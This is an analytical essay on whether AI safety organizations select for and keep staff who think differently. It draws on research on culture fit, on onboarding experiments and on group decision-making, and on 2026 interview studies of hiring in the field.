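There seems to be no controlled study of whether selecting for culture add changes who gets hired or how they fare afterwards. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning applicants to interviewers who score either fit or add, comparing the offers, and following the recruits for several years. A single AI safety organization hires too few people for this, so several would have to pool their results.

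Even indirect evidence is thin. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found only one study that measured whether people had abilities that the organization as a whole needed. There are more studies of single jobs. In these, an employee's intention to quit had a correlation of −0.50 with how well the job met her needs, but only −0.23 with how well her abilities met the job's demands. If the same holds for whole organizations, filling a gap will not do much to keep the official there. She also has to get something she wants from the job, such as influence over decisions or colleagues who can follow her work.

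Some of the studies they reviewed also distinguished people who had more of a quality than their organization from people who had less. Having less did little harm, but employees who valued something much more than their organization did were far less happy. The official is in that position if she cares about public consent and her colleagues think it can wait. An organization that hires someone because she cares about something it neglects is creating the kind of mismatch that people find hardest.

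### Two candidates

Suppose the official is competing for one post with a recent machine-learning graduate who already knows half the staff. Before the interviews, the organization decides to score each candidate from 1 to 5 on commitment to the mission, skill at the job, and expertise that nobody on the staff has. After the interviews, someone suggests adding a score for fit.

| Criterion | Official | Graduate |
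|---|---|---|
| Mission | 4 | 5 |
| Skill | 4 | 5 |
| Missing expertise | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |
| Fit (overall impression) | 2 | 5 |
| New total | 15 | 16 |

The official led by two points and now trails by one, although the interviewers have learned nothing new about her work. If their impression of fit reflects her commitment, they have counted commitment twice. If it reflects familiarity, they have taken back most of the points they gave her for expertise the organization lacks, because anyone who brings knowledge from a distant field is bound to seem less familiar than someone from the interviewers' own field.

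The low score may reflect a real problem, such as her ignoring every criticism of her plan. In that case, the interviewers should name the working norm and score both candidates on it. If both took criticism well and got a 4, the official would win by 17 to 15.

The graduate could also win fairly. If the organization counted skill three times because the job is mostly programming, the original scores would tie at 21, and any greater weight would put the graduate ahead. Weighting skill this heavily is reasonable, as long as the organization decides to do so before anyone knows whom it favors.

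Deleting the fit score may not be enough, because an interviewer's impression of fit can affect the other scores. The official lacks context, so she asks basic questions and doesn't use the usual vocabulary. An interviewer could easily take one point off her skill score for the vocabulary and one off her mission score for the questions. The candidates would then tie at 11, even though no one had mentioned fit.

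### What better selection can fix

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and each interviewer scores the answers against standards agreed in advance, before hearing what the others think. The banker who skipped the numerical questions could not have done so in this format. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job, such as reviewing a flawed safety plan, so interviewers can judge more than conversation.

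Rivera's comparison of industries suggests that evaluators give less weight to fit when they test candidates on job-related problems. Law firms relied on informal conversation, and 75% of their evaluators ranked fit first. Banks added a few simple questions about finance, and 65% of their evaluators did so. Consulting firms had candidates work through a business problem for 20 to 30 minutes, and only 40% did. The demands of the job don't seem to explain this pattern, since consultants do the most teamwork but were the least likely to rank fit first. However, the three industries differ in many other ways, and one consulting manager still advanced a likeable candidate who had done poorly on the problem.

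Structure makes interviewers apply the same standard to everyone, but that standard may still be a bad one. If the staff write the model answer to the safety-plan exercise, they will probably reward the flaws they would have spotted themselves. The official might find a different flaw, such as the plan's reliance on hospitals reporting injuries within a day, and get no marks for it. An organization that lacks a kind of expertise has no one who can assess it, so it needs an outside expert to help write the exercise and mark that part. If names were removed from the answers, markers wouldn't know where candidates went to university, but they would still see how candidates reason.

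Suppose all of this works so well that the organization of 100 doubles the minority's share of recruits from 20% to 40%. With the same rates of leaving and conversion, the minority's long-run share of the staff rises from 6.7% to 14.3%. But only 31% of each year's minority recruits will still be there and still think differently after three years, the same as before. That share could even fall, because interviewers who stop screening for familiarity will let in people who are further from the common type and somewhat more likely to leave. Once the official has joined, the colleagues who found her hard to talk to at lunch will also decide whom to invite onto a project and whose objections to take seriously.

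## Experiments on keeping and using newcomers' differences

Employers have more control over how they treat new hires than over who applies, and researchers have tested a few inexpensive changes to that treatment. In one experiment, a company changed one hour of new hires' first day. In others, people who knew or believed different things had to make a decision together.

### An hour on the first day

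Wipro runs call centers in India that answer customers' questions for other companies, on subjects such as airline tickets and printers. Such call centers typically lose 50–70% of their staff every year. In *Breaking Them in or Eliciting Their Best?*, Cable, Gino and Staats (2013) tested two new orientations on agents who joined between November 2010 and January 2011.

New agents at Wipro start in batches of 15 to 25 and train together. The researchers assigned each batch to one of three introductions. The control group had the usual introduction, mostly skills training. A second group also had an hour about the company, in which a senior leader and a star performer explained why Wipro was outstanding, and the agents discussed what made them proud to join.

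The third group spent an hour focused on themselves. A senior leader told them that the job would let them be themselves, and they worked alone on a puzzle about surviving in a life raft. They then answered questions such as "What three words best describe you as an individual?", described a time when they had been at their best, and used their answers to introduce themselves to their future workmates. They got sweatshirts with their own names on them, while the second group's had the company's name.

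By the end of May 2011, 55% of the 605 agents had left. Turnover was 47% higher in the control group than in the group introduced through their own strengths, and 27% higher in the company-pride group, which implies roughly these rates:

| Introduction | Agents | Left by end of May |
|---|---|---|
| Own strengths | 96 | 40% |
| Company pride | 101 | 51% |
| Usual training only | 408 | 59% |

After adjusting for age, sex, experience, site and customer account, Cable and colleagues estimated that the odds of leaving were 2.6 times as high with the usual training as with the strengths session, and 3.5 times as high with the company-pride session. The raw rates give ratios of about 2.2 and 1.5, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the adjustments.

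Wipro also supplied customer ratings for 97 agents on one account, and these averaged 61%. Agents with the usual training scored about 10 points lower than the strengths group. Agents in the company-pride group scored about 6 points lower than the strengths group, but that gap was not statistically significant.

The groups differed from the start. The correlations in the paper imply that agents in the strengths group had about 14 months of previous work experience on average, compared with five months in the company-pride group and two in the control group. More experienced agents were less likely to leave. The researchers adjusted for experience, but groups that differ this much may also differ in ways nobody recorded. Assigning whole batches makes such differences more likely, because 96 people fill only about four to six batches, and one good trainer could affect everyone in a batch.

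To explain why the strengths session might have worked, Cable and colleagues pointed to the strain of putting on a front at work and to research showing that people withdraw from relationships in which they feel misunderstood. On this account, a newcomer who has told her workmates what she is good at has less to hide and can expect them to notice when she does it. A simpler explanation is that people who talk about themselves on the first day make friends sooner.

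To test their explanation, the researchers ran a laboratory version with 175 students, who joined a "research team" for a session of data entry and other tasks. The next day, 74% of those introduced through their own strengths came back for more paid work, compared with 55% of the control group and 54% of those who had read about how good the team was. They also made more correct entries (106, compared with 99 and 97) and felt freer to be themselves. This feeling statistically accounted for part of the other effects.

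This second study deserves little weight. Francesca Gino ran it, and her two co-authors say they have never had its raw data. Their statements appear on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data for their joint papers. In 2023 a Harvard committee found Gino guilty of research misconduct in a case that began with four other papers (Poets&Quants, 2025). Gino denies ever falsifying data, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Embattled by Data Fraud Allegations, Business School Professor Francesca Gino*, and her lawsuit against the university was still going on in July 2026. The Wipro study deserves more weight. Staats led the collection and analysis of its data, and Cable wrote in 2023 that the co-authors still had the data and had replicated the results. Their agreement with Wipro prevents them from sharing the data, so outsiders can't check the results.

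Even if the Wipro result is right, it only shows an effect on whether people stayed. The researchers did not ask the agents what they believed or check whether they solved customers' problems in their own way. The job left little room for that, since Indian call-center agents often have to adopt a Western accent and manner. Cable and colleagues suggested that this kind of introduction could counteract the growing similarity that Schneider described, but they did not test the idea or report whether the session did more for misfits than for other agents.

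That last question matters a lot in the organization of 100. If a better introduction cut the minority's yearly exit rate by a third, roughly the difference between the strengths and control groups, the minority's long-run share of the staff would rise only from 6.7% to 7.8%, because conversion would continue as before. If the introduction cut everyone's exit rate by a third, the minority's share would fall to 5.3%, because fewer posts would open up for new recruits.

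### Facts that only one person knows

Keeping the public-health official does little good if her colleagues never learn what she knows. Suppose she and two colleagues have to choose between project A, an automated test for dangerous behavior in AI models, and project B, a system for collecting reports of injuries. All three know the same four facts in favor of A. Six equally important facts favor B, but each person knows only two of them, with no overlap.

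Each group member sees the same four reasons for A and two for B, so they all prefer A. Together they know four reasons for A and six for B, so B is the better choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see the best option until they combine what they know.

Discussion often fails to reveal it, even if everyone is honest and trying to help. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all three know has a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. On average, the group would hear 2.6 reasons for A and 1.8 for B. People would have to mention about 63% of what they know for the group to hear as many reasons for B as for A.

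*Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel whose members come from different fields. They may spend their time on what they can all judge, such as an applicant's track record, and neglect what only one of them is qualified to assess.

Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first hidden-profile experiment in 1985, with groups of four. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of the groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was divided among them. A meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective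 information processing*.

Stasser and Titus gave some groups information that should have split them into two camps, expecting the members to argue and bring out the missing facts. Only 12% of those groups found the best option, compared with 24% of groups whose members had all been led toward the same wrong one.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspected the method was at fault, since giving people different information does not guarantee that they will disagree. In their own experiment, students acted as a committee choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only some of these points, selected so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest. The researchers asked each student for a first choice and used the answers to form groups of three. They told the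 groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew something the others didn't.

| Members' first choices | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, and wrong | 28 | 7% |
| Different, but all wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Different, with one right | 42 | 62% |
| Any (everyone had full information) | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Members of one group found that their first choices matched and stopped without exchanging any information.

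If this applies to AI safety organizations, the official can improve a decision even when she is wrong about it, because her colleagues have to go back over the evidence to answer her. The result is not very secure, though, because the difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). The 62% may also be partly due to the students' ability, since the researchers could not choose who would see through the misleading information, and those who did may have been unusually good at the task.

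In the 2006 experiment, a lone dissenter did as much good as three-way disagreement. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, groups with one dissenter found the best option only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for groups in which all three members disagreed. But that experiment had only three options, so whenever all three members disagreed, one of them already favored the best option. The 2006 experiment separated the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who was already right.

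Disagreement about the decision itself helped in these experiments. That is a narrower kind of difference than being a different sort of person. *Do Birds of a Feather Always Flock Together?* (Wax and Warren, 2024) studied 139 laboratory teams (417 people) and found that deep-level diversity, meaning differences in underlying characteristics such as values and personality, only marginally predicted team performance.

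### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

An organization that wants disagreement might ask a staff member to play devil's advocate instead of hiring anyone unusual. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted this would work and tested it in two experiments. She described both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, groups of four decided how much money to award an accident victim. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could script the messages each participant read. The participants all favored a low award. Some then read messages from a person who sincerely wanted a high award, while others read the same messages from a person the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter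 considered both sides, but those who had faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the second experiment, which was about a management problem. This time the researchers tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own views were unknown, one known to agree with the majority, and one known to believe what she was arguing. The third kind differed from a sincere dissenter only in that someone had asked her to play the part. Yet participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when they faced the sincere dissenter. Nemeth suggested that people don't engage with someone who is playing a role because they can't change her mind.

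These experiments measured the ideas individuals came up with after reading a script, and did not test whether groups made better decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues pointed out that more creative solutions are not necessarily better, and that reading a dissenting opinion may be quite different from arguing with the person who holds it.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment in which 201 employees and managers from various organizations argued face to face in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others did not, and some used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favor, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. This is better evidence about workplaces than most of these experiments because the participants worked in organizations,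 though they were still doing a set task.

Other researchers have found that devil's advocates do help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on a hidden-profile task than groups that simply talked. They also had more personal friction, which the researchers thought could make a decision harder to carry out. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups were less prone to keep putting money into a losing option when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

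The results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different comparisons. A devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still worse than someone who actually disagrees. If the official resigned, her colleagues could take turns asking what a public-health expert would say. That might improve some of their meetings, but they would be asking only the questions they could think of themselves.

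Friction from dissent matters more in an organization than in a laboratory. A student who holds out against two strangers in an experiment goes home after an hour or two and never has to see them again. An employee has to work with the same people the next day and may need their help with her own project. The experiments therefore show what dissent can do for a group once it is voiced, but they leave out most of what discourages employees from voicing it.

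### What an employer could do

Groups can still decide wrongly when their members write down their judgements independently before a meeting, which is the easiest measure these experiments seem to support. Every student on the pilot-selection committees did this, including those in the groups that succeeded 7% of the time. In the choice between projects A and B, a written vote would produce three votes for A. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* makes the same point with an example of three people judging a suspect. If they all know the same two incriminating facts and each also knows a different exonerating one, every way of combining their verdicts gives "guilty", even though most of the evidence points to innocence.

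People should therefore write down what they know as well as what they would choose. If the official and her colleagues each listed their facts and someone combined the lists, the group would have all ten before anyone spoke. It may also be better to collect the facts before asking for a choice, because someone who has committed herself to A may discount the evidence for B when she hears it. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, by Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, examined how individuals' first preferences contribute to these failures.

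This advice is an inference from how the groups failed, since none of these experiments compared groups that listed their facts with groups that didn't. A related measure was tested directly in *Manipulating a synchronous or separatist group orientation to improve performance*, where groups that the researchers had led to value uniqueness solved a hidden profile more often than groups led to value similarity. A manager could try something similar by asking people at the start of a meeting to share things that nobody else is likely to know.

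Another option is to hire several people with the same unusual background at once. No experimenter has tried this with real recruits and tracked whether they kept their views, but there is some indirect support for it. If a second public-health expert knew the official's two facts about project B, and each expert had a 30% chance of mentioning a given fact, the chance of that fact coming up would rise from 30% to 51%. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth also says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenger frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

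How well people know each other also affects whether they share what they know. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, had groups of three work out which suspect had committed a crime. When each person held different clues, groups of strangers did worse than groups in which all three members, or just two, knew each other. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. Two recruits who already know each other may therefore be more willing to say what they know. But the official also needs to get to know her other colleagues, and that could be less likely if the recruits spend all their time together. The simulations of partly separated groups supported having a few regular contacts with everyone else for a similar reason.

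The third measure is to give unusual recruits real decisions to make. None of these researchers compared dissenters who had authority with dissenters who didn't. However, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues required each group to decide unanimously, so the other two members couldn't outvote the dissenter and had to persuade her or be persuaded. In most organizations, two people who agree can go ahead without the third. Some of the benefit of dissent in the experiment may have come from the unanimity rule. If so, an organization that invites the official's objections but lets her decide nothing should expect less benefit from them.

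An organization could test some of this itself by randomly assigning project meetings to begin with either written lists of facts or open discussion. It holds far more meetings than it makes hires, so it would learn something within a year. Judging which decisions were right would take longer, but it could immediately count how many facts previously known to only one person came up in each meeting.

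Authority may also help preserve newcomers' differences. Each time a group solves a hidden profile, its members end up knowing the same things and have less left to tell each other. If the official only attends meetings about other people's projects, she will have passed on most of what she knows within a year or two. But she will keep learning things her colleagues don't know if she runs the injury-reporting system and decides which hospitals to work with and what to count.

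## How AI safety organizations attract and choose people

Better orientations and meetings only help people an organization has already hired. The most detailed recent accounts of who gets hired in AI safety are two interview studies from 2026. Both appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Much of AI safety grew out of that movement.

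For the employer study, which came first, the researchers contacted about 20 organizations and obtained seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. For the entrant study, they held another 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to get into AI safety and 7 with leaders of organizations or people who work on recruitment.

The authors were trying to enter the field themselves and acknowledged that this inclined them to see a problem. Most of the entrants came to them through the first study, so people with frustrating stories probably had more reason to take part. There was little coverage of technical laboratories, and the employer study mostly covered operations and management jobs.

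### Who applies

Experienced outsiders are applying. One organization received 670 applications for a special-projects job. The professionals in the entrant study had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as government, law and health care. At least three of them had left secure, well-paid jobs. One hiring manager said at least 20 candidates in each round looked ready to advance.

Several other employers in the employer study, however, said that open advertisements brought in few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field. Some employers in the entrant study complained about AI-written applications and about candidates who could not discuss the experience listed on their résumés.

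People from different occupations can still hold similar beliefs. Many of the entrants said they were worried about catastrophic risks from AI, which is why they applied. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) describes a web developer who was worried about AI's effect on web design and saw a recommended video about AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. After more reading and an introductory course on effective altruism, the developer was sure that AI safety was the right field. People who found the same video unconvincing presumably didn't apply to AI safety organizations, so they were missing from the applicant pool before employers chose anyone.

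How employers describe themselves can also affect who applies. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, reports that its written account of its culture appealed to several interviewees and prompted them to apply. This is the attraction step of Schneider's model, though we don't know who read the account and decided against applying.

### Referrals, fellowships and headhunters

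People most often joined the organizations in the employer study through a personal connection. Four interviewees said so, and all but one of the others implied it. Research managers were often past fellows of the same organization, and researchers sometimes became managers because the organization had not hired one from outside.

Technical organizations seem to hire in much the same way. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, mostly on the technical side. They put the most trust in having worked with a candidate themselves, or in hearing from a trusted colleague who had. MATS attributed this to a shortage of senior researchers. A bad hire is a serious problem when nobody has time to supervise a struggling recruit.

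Referrals also save recruiters time. Recruiters in the entrant study spent between 30 seconds and five minutes on each application. Reading 670 applications would take 56 hours at five minutes each and less than six hours at 30 seconds each. But an unfamiliar career is hard to understand that quickly. Some employers pay for referrals. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, offers $5,000 for one that leads to a hire, according to the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026).

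Referrals could shrink the minority in the organization of 100. Suppose half of all recruits come from an open pool in which 20% reason differently, and half come through staff who recommend people who reason as they do. If the minority is a share m of the staff, its share of recruits is 0.10 + 0.5m. With the original rates of leaving and conversion, its long-run share of the staff falls from 6.7% to 3.9%. If every recruit came through a referral, the minority would eventually disappear. Neither interview study checked whether people in AI safety recommend others who think like them. Referrals could also bring in people who reason differently, for example if a well-connected public-health official recommended epidemiologists.

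Researchers usually enter AI safety through a fellowship, a few months of work supervised by a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical fellowships in 2026, although many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Far fewer programs exist for people in operations and management, so they depend more on personal connections.

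Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined nearly 650 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, although Clay judged this quickly and without a fixed definition. Only 12.4% had done another fellowship first, which suggests that these programs admit many people from outside the usual sequence of fellowships. The 12.4% may be an undercount, because the data came from LinkedIn, where people often leave out less prestigious programs.

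Fellowships may also begin socializing people before they are hired. A fellow who has spent three months with a mentor has had time to learn the field's vocabulary and be persuaded by its arguments. If she then joins an organization that measures recruits' beliefs on their first day, any beliefs she adopted during the fellowship will look like a result of selection.

When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 said the program had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumés, 24 said it had given them professional connections, and 21 said it had gotten them a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and most of those who responded were successful alumni. Even so, the answers suggest a fellowship gives people some of the same connections that referrals rely on.

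Mentoring and headhunting could also widen the pool. Kairos, which runs training programs for students and early-career researchers, expects to accept well over 500 people in the next round of its mentoring program, SPAR. Kairos has identified about 80 people who went on to full-time jobs. The careers charity 80,000 Hours runs a headhunting service. De Santis (2026) reports that the service made 187 searches for 79 organizations in one quarter, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and has helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

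Headhunting can get around the limits of personal networks. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports that in late 2025 hiring managers contacted 647 people through the headhunting service whom they had not known about before. But people unknown to a manager do not necessarily think differently, and those in a database of candidates for AI safety jobs have already shown some interest in the field. None of these figures measures what share of the field's staff came in by each route.

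### Tests of commitment

Five interviewees involved in hiring in the entrant study described questions about values that mostly measured familiarity with the community. The questions covered which events candidates had attended, which programs they had done and whether they knew the community's vocabulary. The bankers and lawyers Rivera studied made a similar mistake when they treated shared pastimes as merit.

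The employer study suggested that some managers also mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of commitment, since few hiring processes assess the two separately. A newcomer who cares a great deal about AI risk may not know how people in the field usually express that concern, while a less committed candidate may have learned what to say.

Some judgements are about whole professions. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The commenter objected that public-health staff constantly make decisions under great uncertainty. The hypothetical official could face the same prejudice about the habits of thought that make her useful.

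MATS has the best available data on how applicants' beliefs relate to selection. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program and about 120 received offers. Applicants had to rank AI risks, and each got a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking matched a reference order. Mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by score, but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The bottom fifth therefore made up about 20% of applicants but only 9% of those ranked, while the top fifth made up 19% of applicants and 34% of those ranked.

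The analysis is unsigned and appears to be internal planning work. People who know the field well may both match the reference order and be better at the research, so the analysis does not show that anyone was rejected for ranking the risks differently. But it treats the score as a test of whether applicants work on AI safety for the right reasons, although a low score could also reflect missing context or real disagreement. The public-health official, for example, might well rank the risks differently because of what she knows about earlier disasters.

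The same analysis calls the ranking question a cheap and effective screen and recommends keeping it. The question predicted well whom mentors would choose, but MATS did not yet have ratings of those fellows' work. MATS's experience with an automated coding test is a reason for caution, because in three cohorts the test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. This may be partly because a test does little to distinguish among people who have all done well on it.

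References matter too. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those without one. The second group includes people who never supplied a reference, many of whom had dropped out early. Excluding them raises that group's rate to about 8.9%, still less than half the first group's. Applicants with a referee from an industry unrelated to AI did worst, at 4.4%. Although the analysis describes government referees as a negative sign, its own figures show that mentors ranked 12.2% of applicants who had one and 8.3% of those who did not.

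MATS says publicly that it welcomes talented people whom traditional pipelines overlook. But for its experimental research track, it multiplies an applicant's research skills score by 0.6 if their experience is far from the work they apply for. Research skills count for 50% of the total score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%.

Suppose an epidemiologist and a machine-learning researcher both score 80 out of 100 on every criterion. The researcher's total is 80, but the epidemiologist's is 24 + 28 + 12 = 64 because their research score is discounted. Even with a perfect research score, the epidemiologist would reach only 70. The discount is reasonable if research skills transfer poorly between fields, but it also makes it harder to get in for people trained to approach problems differently.

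### What organizations publish

Some employers say openly that they want people with certain beliefs. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) lists mission alignment among the qualities that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team especially wants. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Team members accept that AGI might come soon, that it poses unprecedented and possibly existential risks, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it.

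The public-health official might agree about the responsibility but doubt that AGI is coming soon. The team does say that its members disagree significantly about the details and the best plan, and that anyone can raise an objection and be heard. If she got through the interviews, she might find it a good place to argue. The team also tells applicants without relevant jobs to explain why they want to switch, so they can show commitment without having worked in the field.

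Google DeepMind also describes how the team differs from other safety teams, including its focus on much more capable future systems. It says it does so mainly to select candidates who like this approach, which is a very direct statement of Schneider's attraction step. The team also admits that this focus has probably made it late to useful work on present systems. A colleague who habitually starts from present-day evidence might have helped it begin that work sooner.

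Other organizations publish less about beliefs. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, begins its list with "a deep interest in AI safety and mitigating potential risks". Apollo Research's *We're hiring* lists truth-seeking first among the organization's values and being mission-driven second. A person could meet either standard and still disagree with most of the staff about which risks matter.

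METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, lists work tests, technical and behavioral interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office in its *Careers*, but no values criteria. An older advertisement, METR's *Technical Recruiter*, asked for someone to assess candidates' technical skills, culture fit and mission alignment. METR may have dropped the last two criteria, or it may now assess them in the behavioral interviews. What employers publish affects who applies, but only a record of hiring decisions would show how much a difference in belief counts against a candidate.

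### Giving up before getting in

Seven of the entrants reached a point where continuing felt unsustainable. One professional went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team. Nine did not know which signals employers cared about, and one interviewee described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Many applicants got little or no explanation when they were turned down.

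People with savings or a partner's income can more easily take on unpaid projects and badly paid first jobs. Three interviewees said they could afford the move but knew others who couldn't. An organization may therefore think it is choosing among everyone who was interested, when some of them ran out of money before it could consider them.

These withdrawals resemble Schneider's attrition, but they happen before hiring and so never appear in turnover figures. The study does not show that they are selective, because the researchers did not compare the beliefs of people who gave up with those of people who carried on. The seven also cannot be used to estimate how often entrants give up, because of how the researchers found them. Not everyone who stopped applying left the field. Five entrants started their own projects, and three others were considering it.

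Seven entrants thought employers were too cautious, and some organizations reportedly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. Interviewees suggested an idea from other industries, hiring for "culture add", which means screening first for what a candidate would add to the team. The authors did not know how many AI safety organizations already do this.

### Commitment or competence

Employers disagreed about whether to look first for mission alignment or competence. Some chose alignment because they can teach a committed person the context but find it much harder to make an uncommitted person care. Others chose competence, arguing that people who apply for AI safety jobs despite the modest pay and uncertain careers have already shown some commitment, and that further tests of commitment mostly exclude good candidates.

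The argument from pay is weaker at the best-funded employers. METR, for example, advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, so people give up less pay to work there. The argument is stronger at the small organizations that BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, consulted for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Hiring managers at more than ten organizations told BlueDot that candidates did not need years of AI safety experience but did need to care deeply about the risks.

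The two positions also depend on different guesses about how long it takes to learn the context. Several participants in the employer study thought a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks for most operations and management jobs. One organization had hired someone with no AI safety experience who did so and then made a large difference to its work. Several of the 38 leaders in the field who contributed to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) said a course or fellowship could provide enough context for jobs outside technical research, if the person was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience.

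A commenter on the employer study who had run a small AI safety organization doubted that outsiders could learn enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who said otherwise had low standards. The commenter thought that people in the field see the world in very different ways, and that a few bullet points about each view give only the illusion of understanding it. An organization could still hire an accountant who never learned the strategy, the commenter said, but would then have to limit how far that person could be promoted.

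Some of this disagreement arises because people have different jobs in mind. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that organizations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside, but that people who build up the field need knowledge of its organizations and priorities that they can't get from a reading group. Participants in the employer study disagreed even about a single job, research manager. One thought knowledge close to the research was essential, while another thought a senior manager could pick it up in weeks. Nobody has followed people hired under each policy to see who does better.

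A slow introduction has another drawback for an organization that wants cognitive diversity: the longer someone has to study the field before she can get a job, the more time she has to adopt its assumptions. But if she starts with very little context, she may spend her first year raising objections that her colleagues answered long ago. The competence-first policy would probably bring in people with a wider range of beliefs, but only if interviewers can recognize competence in people with unfamiliar careers. Three organizations in the entrant study said they found outside credentials hard to assess.

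Some participants expected the problem to fade as AI safety grows and attracts older, more experienced and more varied people. Others thought that referrals would keep bringing in people like the existing staff. Headhunting and the large number of outside applicants lend some support to the first view, but much of the current growth is in fellowships for young researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that employers hiring for senior operations roles mostly have to choose between committed junior candidates and uncommitted senior ones.

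### Cremer's objection and the replies

The argument over hiring for shared values predates the current hiring boom. In *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, Cremer (2020) argued that effective altruists preferred to work with "value-aligned" people because agreement saves time, but that nobody had clearly defined the term. She thought that in practice it meant agreeing with most of the movement's accepted values, methods and priorities.

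Her account closely resembles Schneider's cycle. Leaders fund and hire people who think like them, these people move between the same few institutions, and anyone who feels out of place leaves or never joins. Critics also hesitate to object because they fear looking slow or losing funding. The movement is then less likely to notice its mistakes, which is especially serious for people trying to act on behalf of all humanity.

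Cremer's evidence was limited, as she acknowledged, and much of it was her own experience between 2015 and 2020. She also cited surveys in which 64% to 81% of effective altruists favored consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, compared with 23% of philosophers. This gap concerns only one question about ethics, and one reader pointed out in reply that consequentialists are naturally drawn to a movement about doing the most good. The surveys don't show how much of the gap came from attraction and how much from the later pressures that Cremer described.

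Several people who replied agreed that the movement was too insular. One worried that selecting for value alignment was an indirect way for managers to hire people who reminded them of themselves. Another defended the preference for agreement, arguing that effective altruists were more like an interest group than a government. This person said they would need to be far more diverse if they were going to decide humanity's future, but that a group devoted to preventing human extinction could reasonably value efficiency, because nearly every ethical view supports that goal. The argument supports sharing a goal better than it supports sharing beliefs about how likely extinction is or how to prevent it.

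Others argued that similarity is useful at first, because a young community needs to agree on something and attract talented people. It can broaden later, they said, whereas a vague community may never focus. March's simulation suggests that waiting too long to broaden may be risky, because once everyone in an organization agrees, they have nobody left to learn from unless it brings in new people.

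Cremer asked effective altruists to define value alignment and find out how much of it was useful. A later post, *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, argued that the term still rarely meant just wanting to do the most good, and usually meant accepting a package of orthodox philosophical, political and methodological views. The team at Google DeepMind has now published a short definition for its own use. It leaves room for disagreement about plans but includes a belief about how soon AGI might arrive.

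AI safety has also become less dependent on effective altruism. According to the employer study, a fellowship connected with the movement used to show employers that a candidate had the right values and some context, but it has become a less reliable signal and nothing has clearly replaced it. This change could help people who never belonged to the movement, or it could make employers rely even more on candidates they already know.

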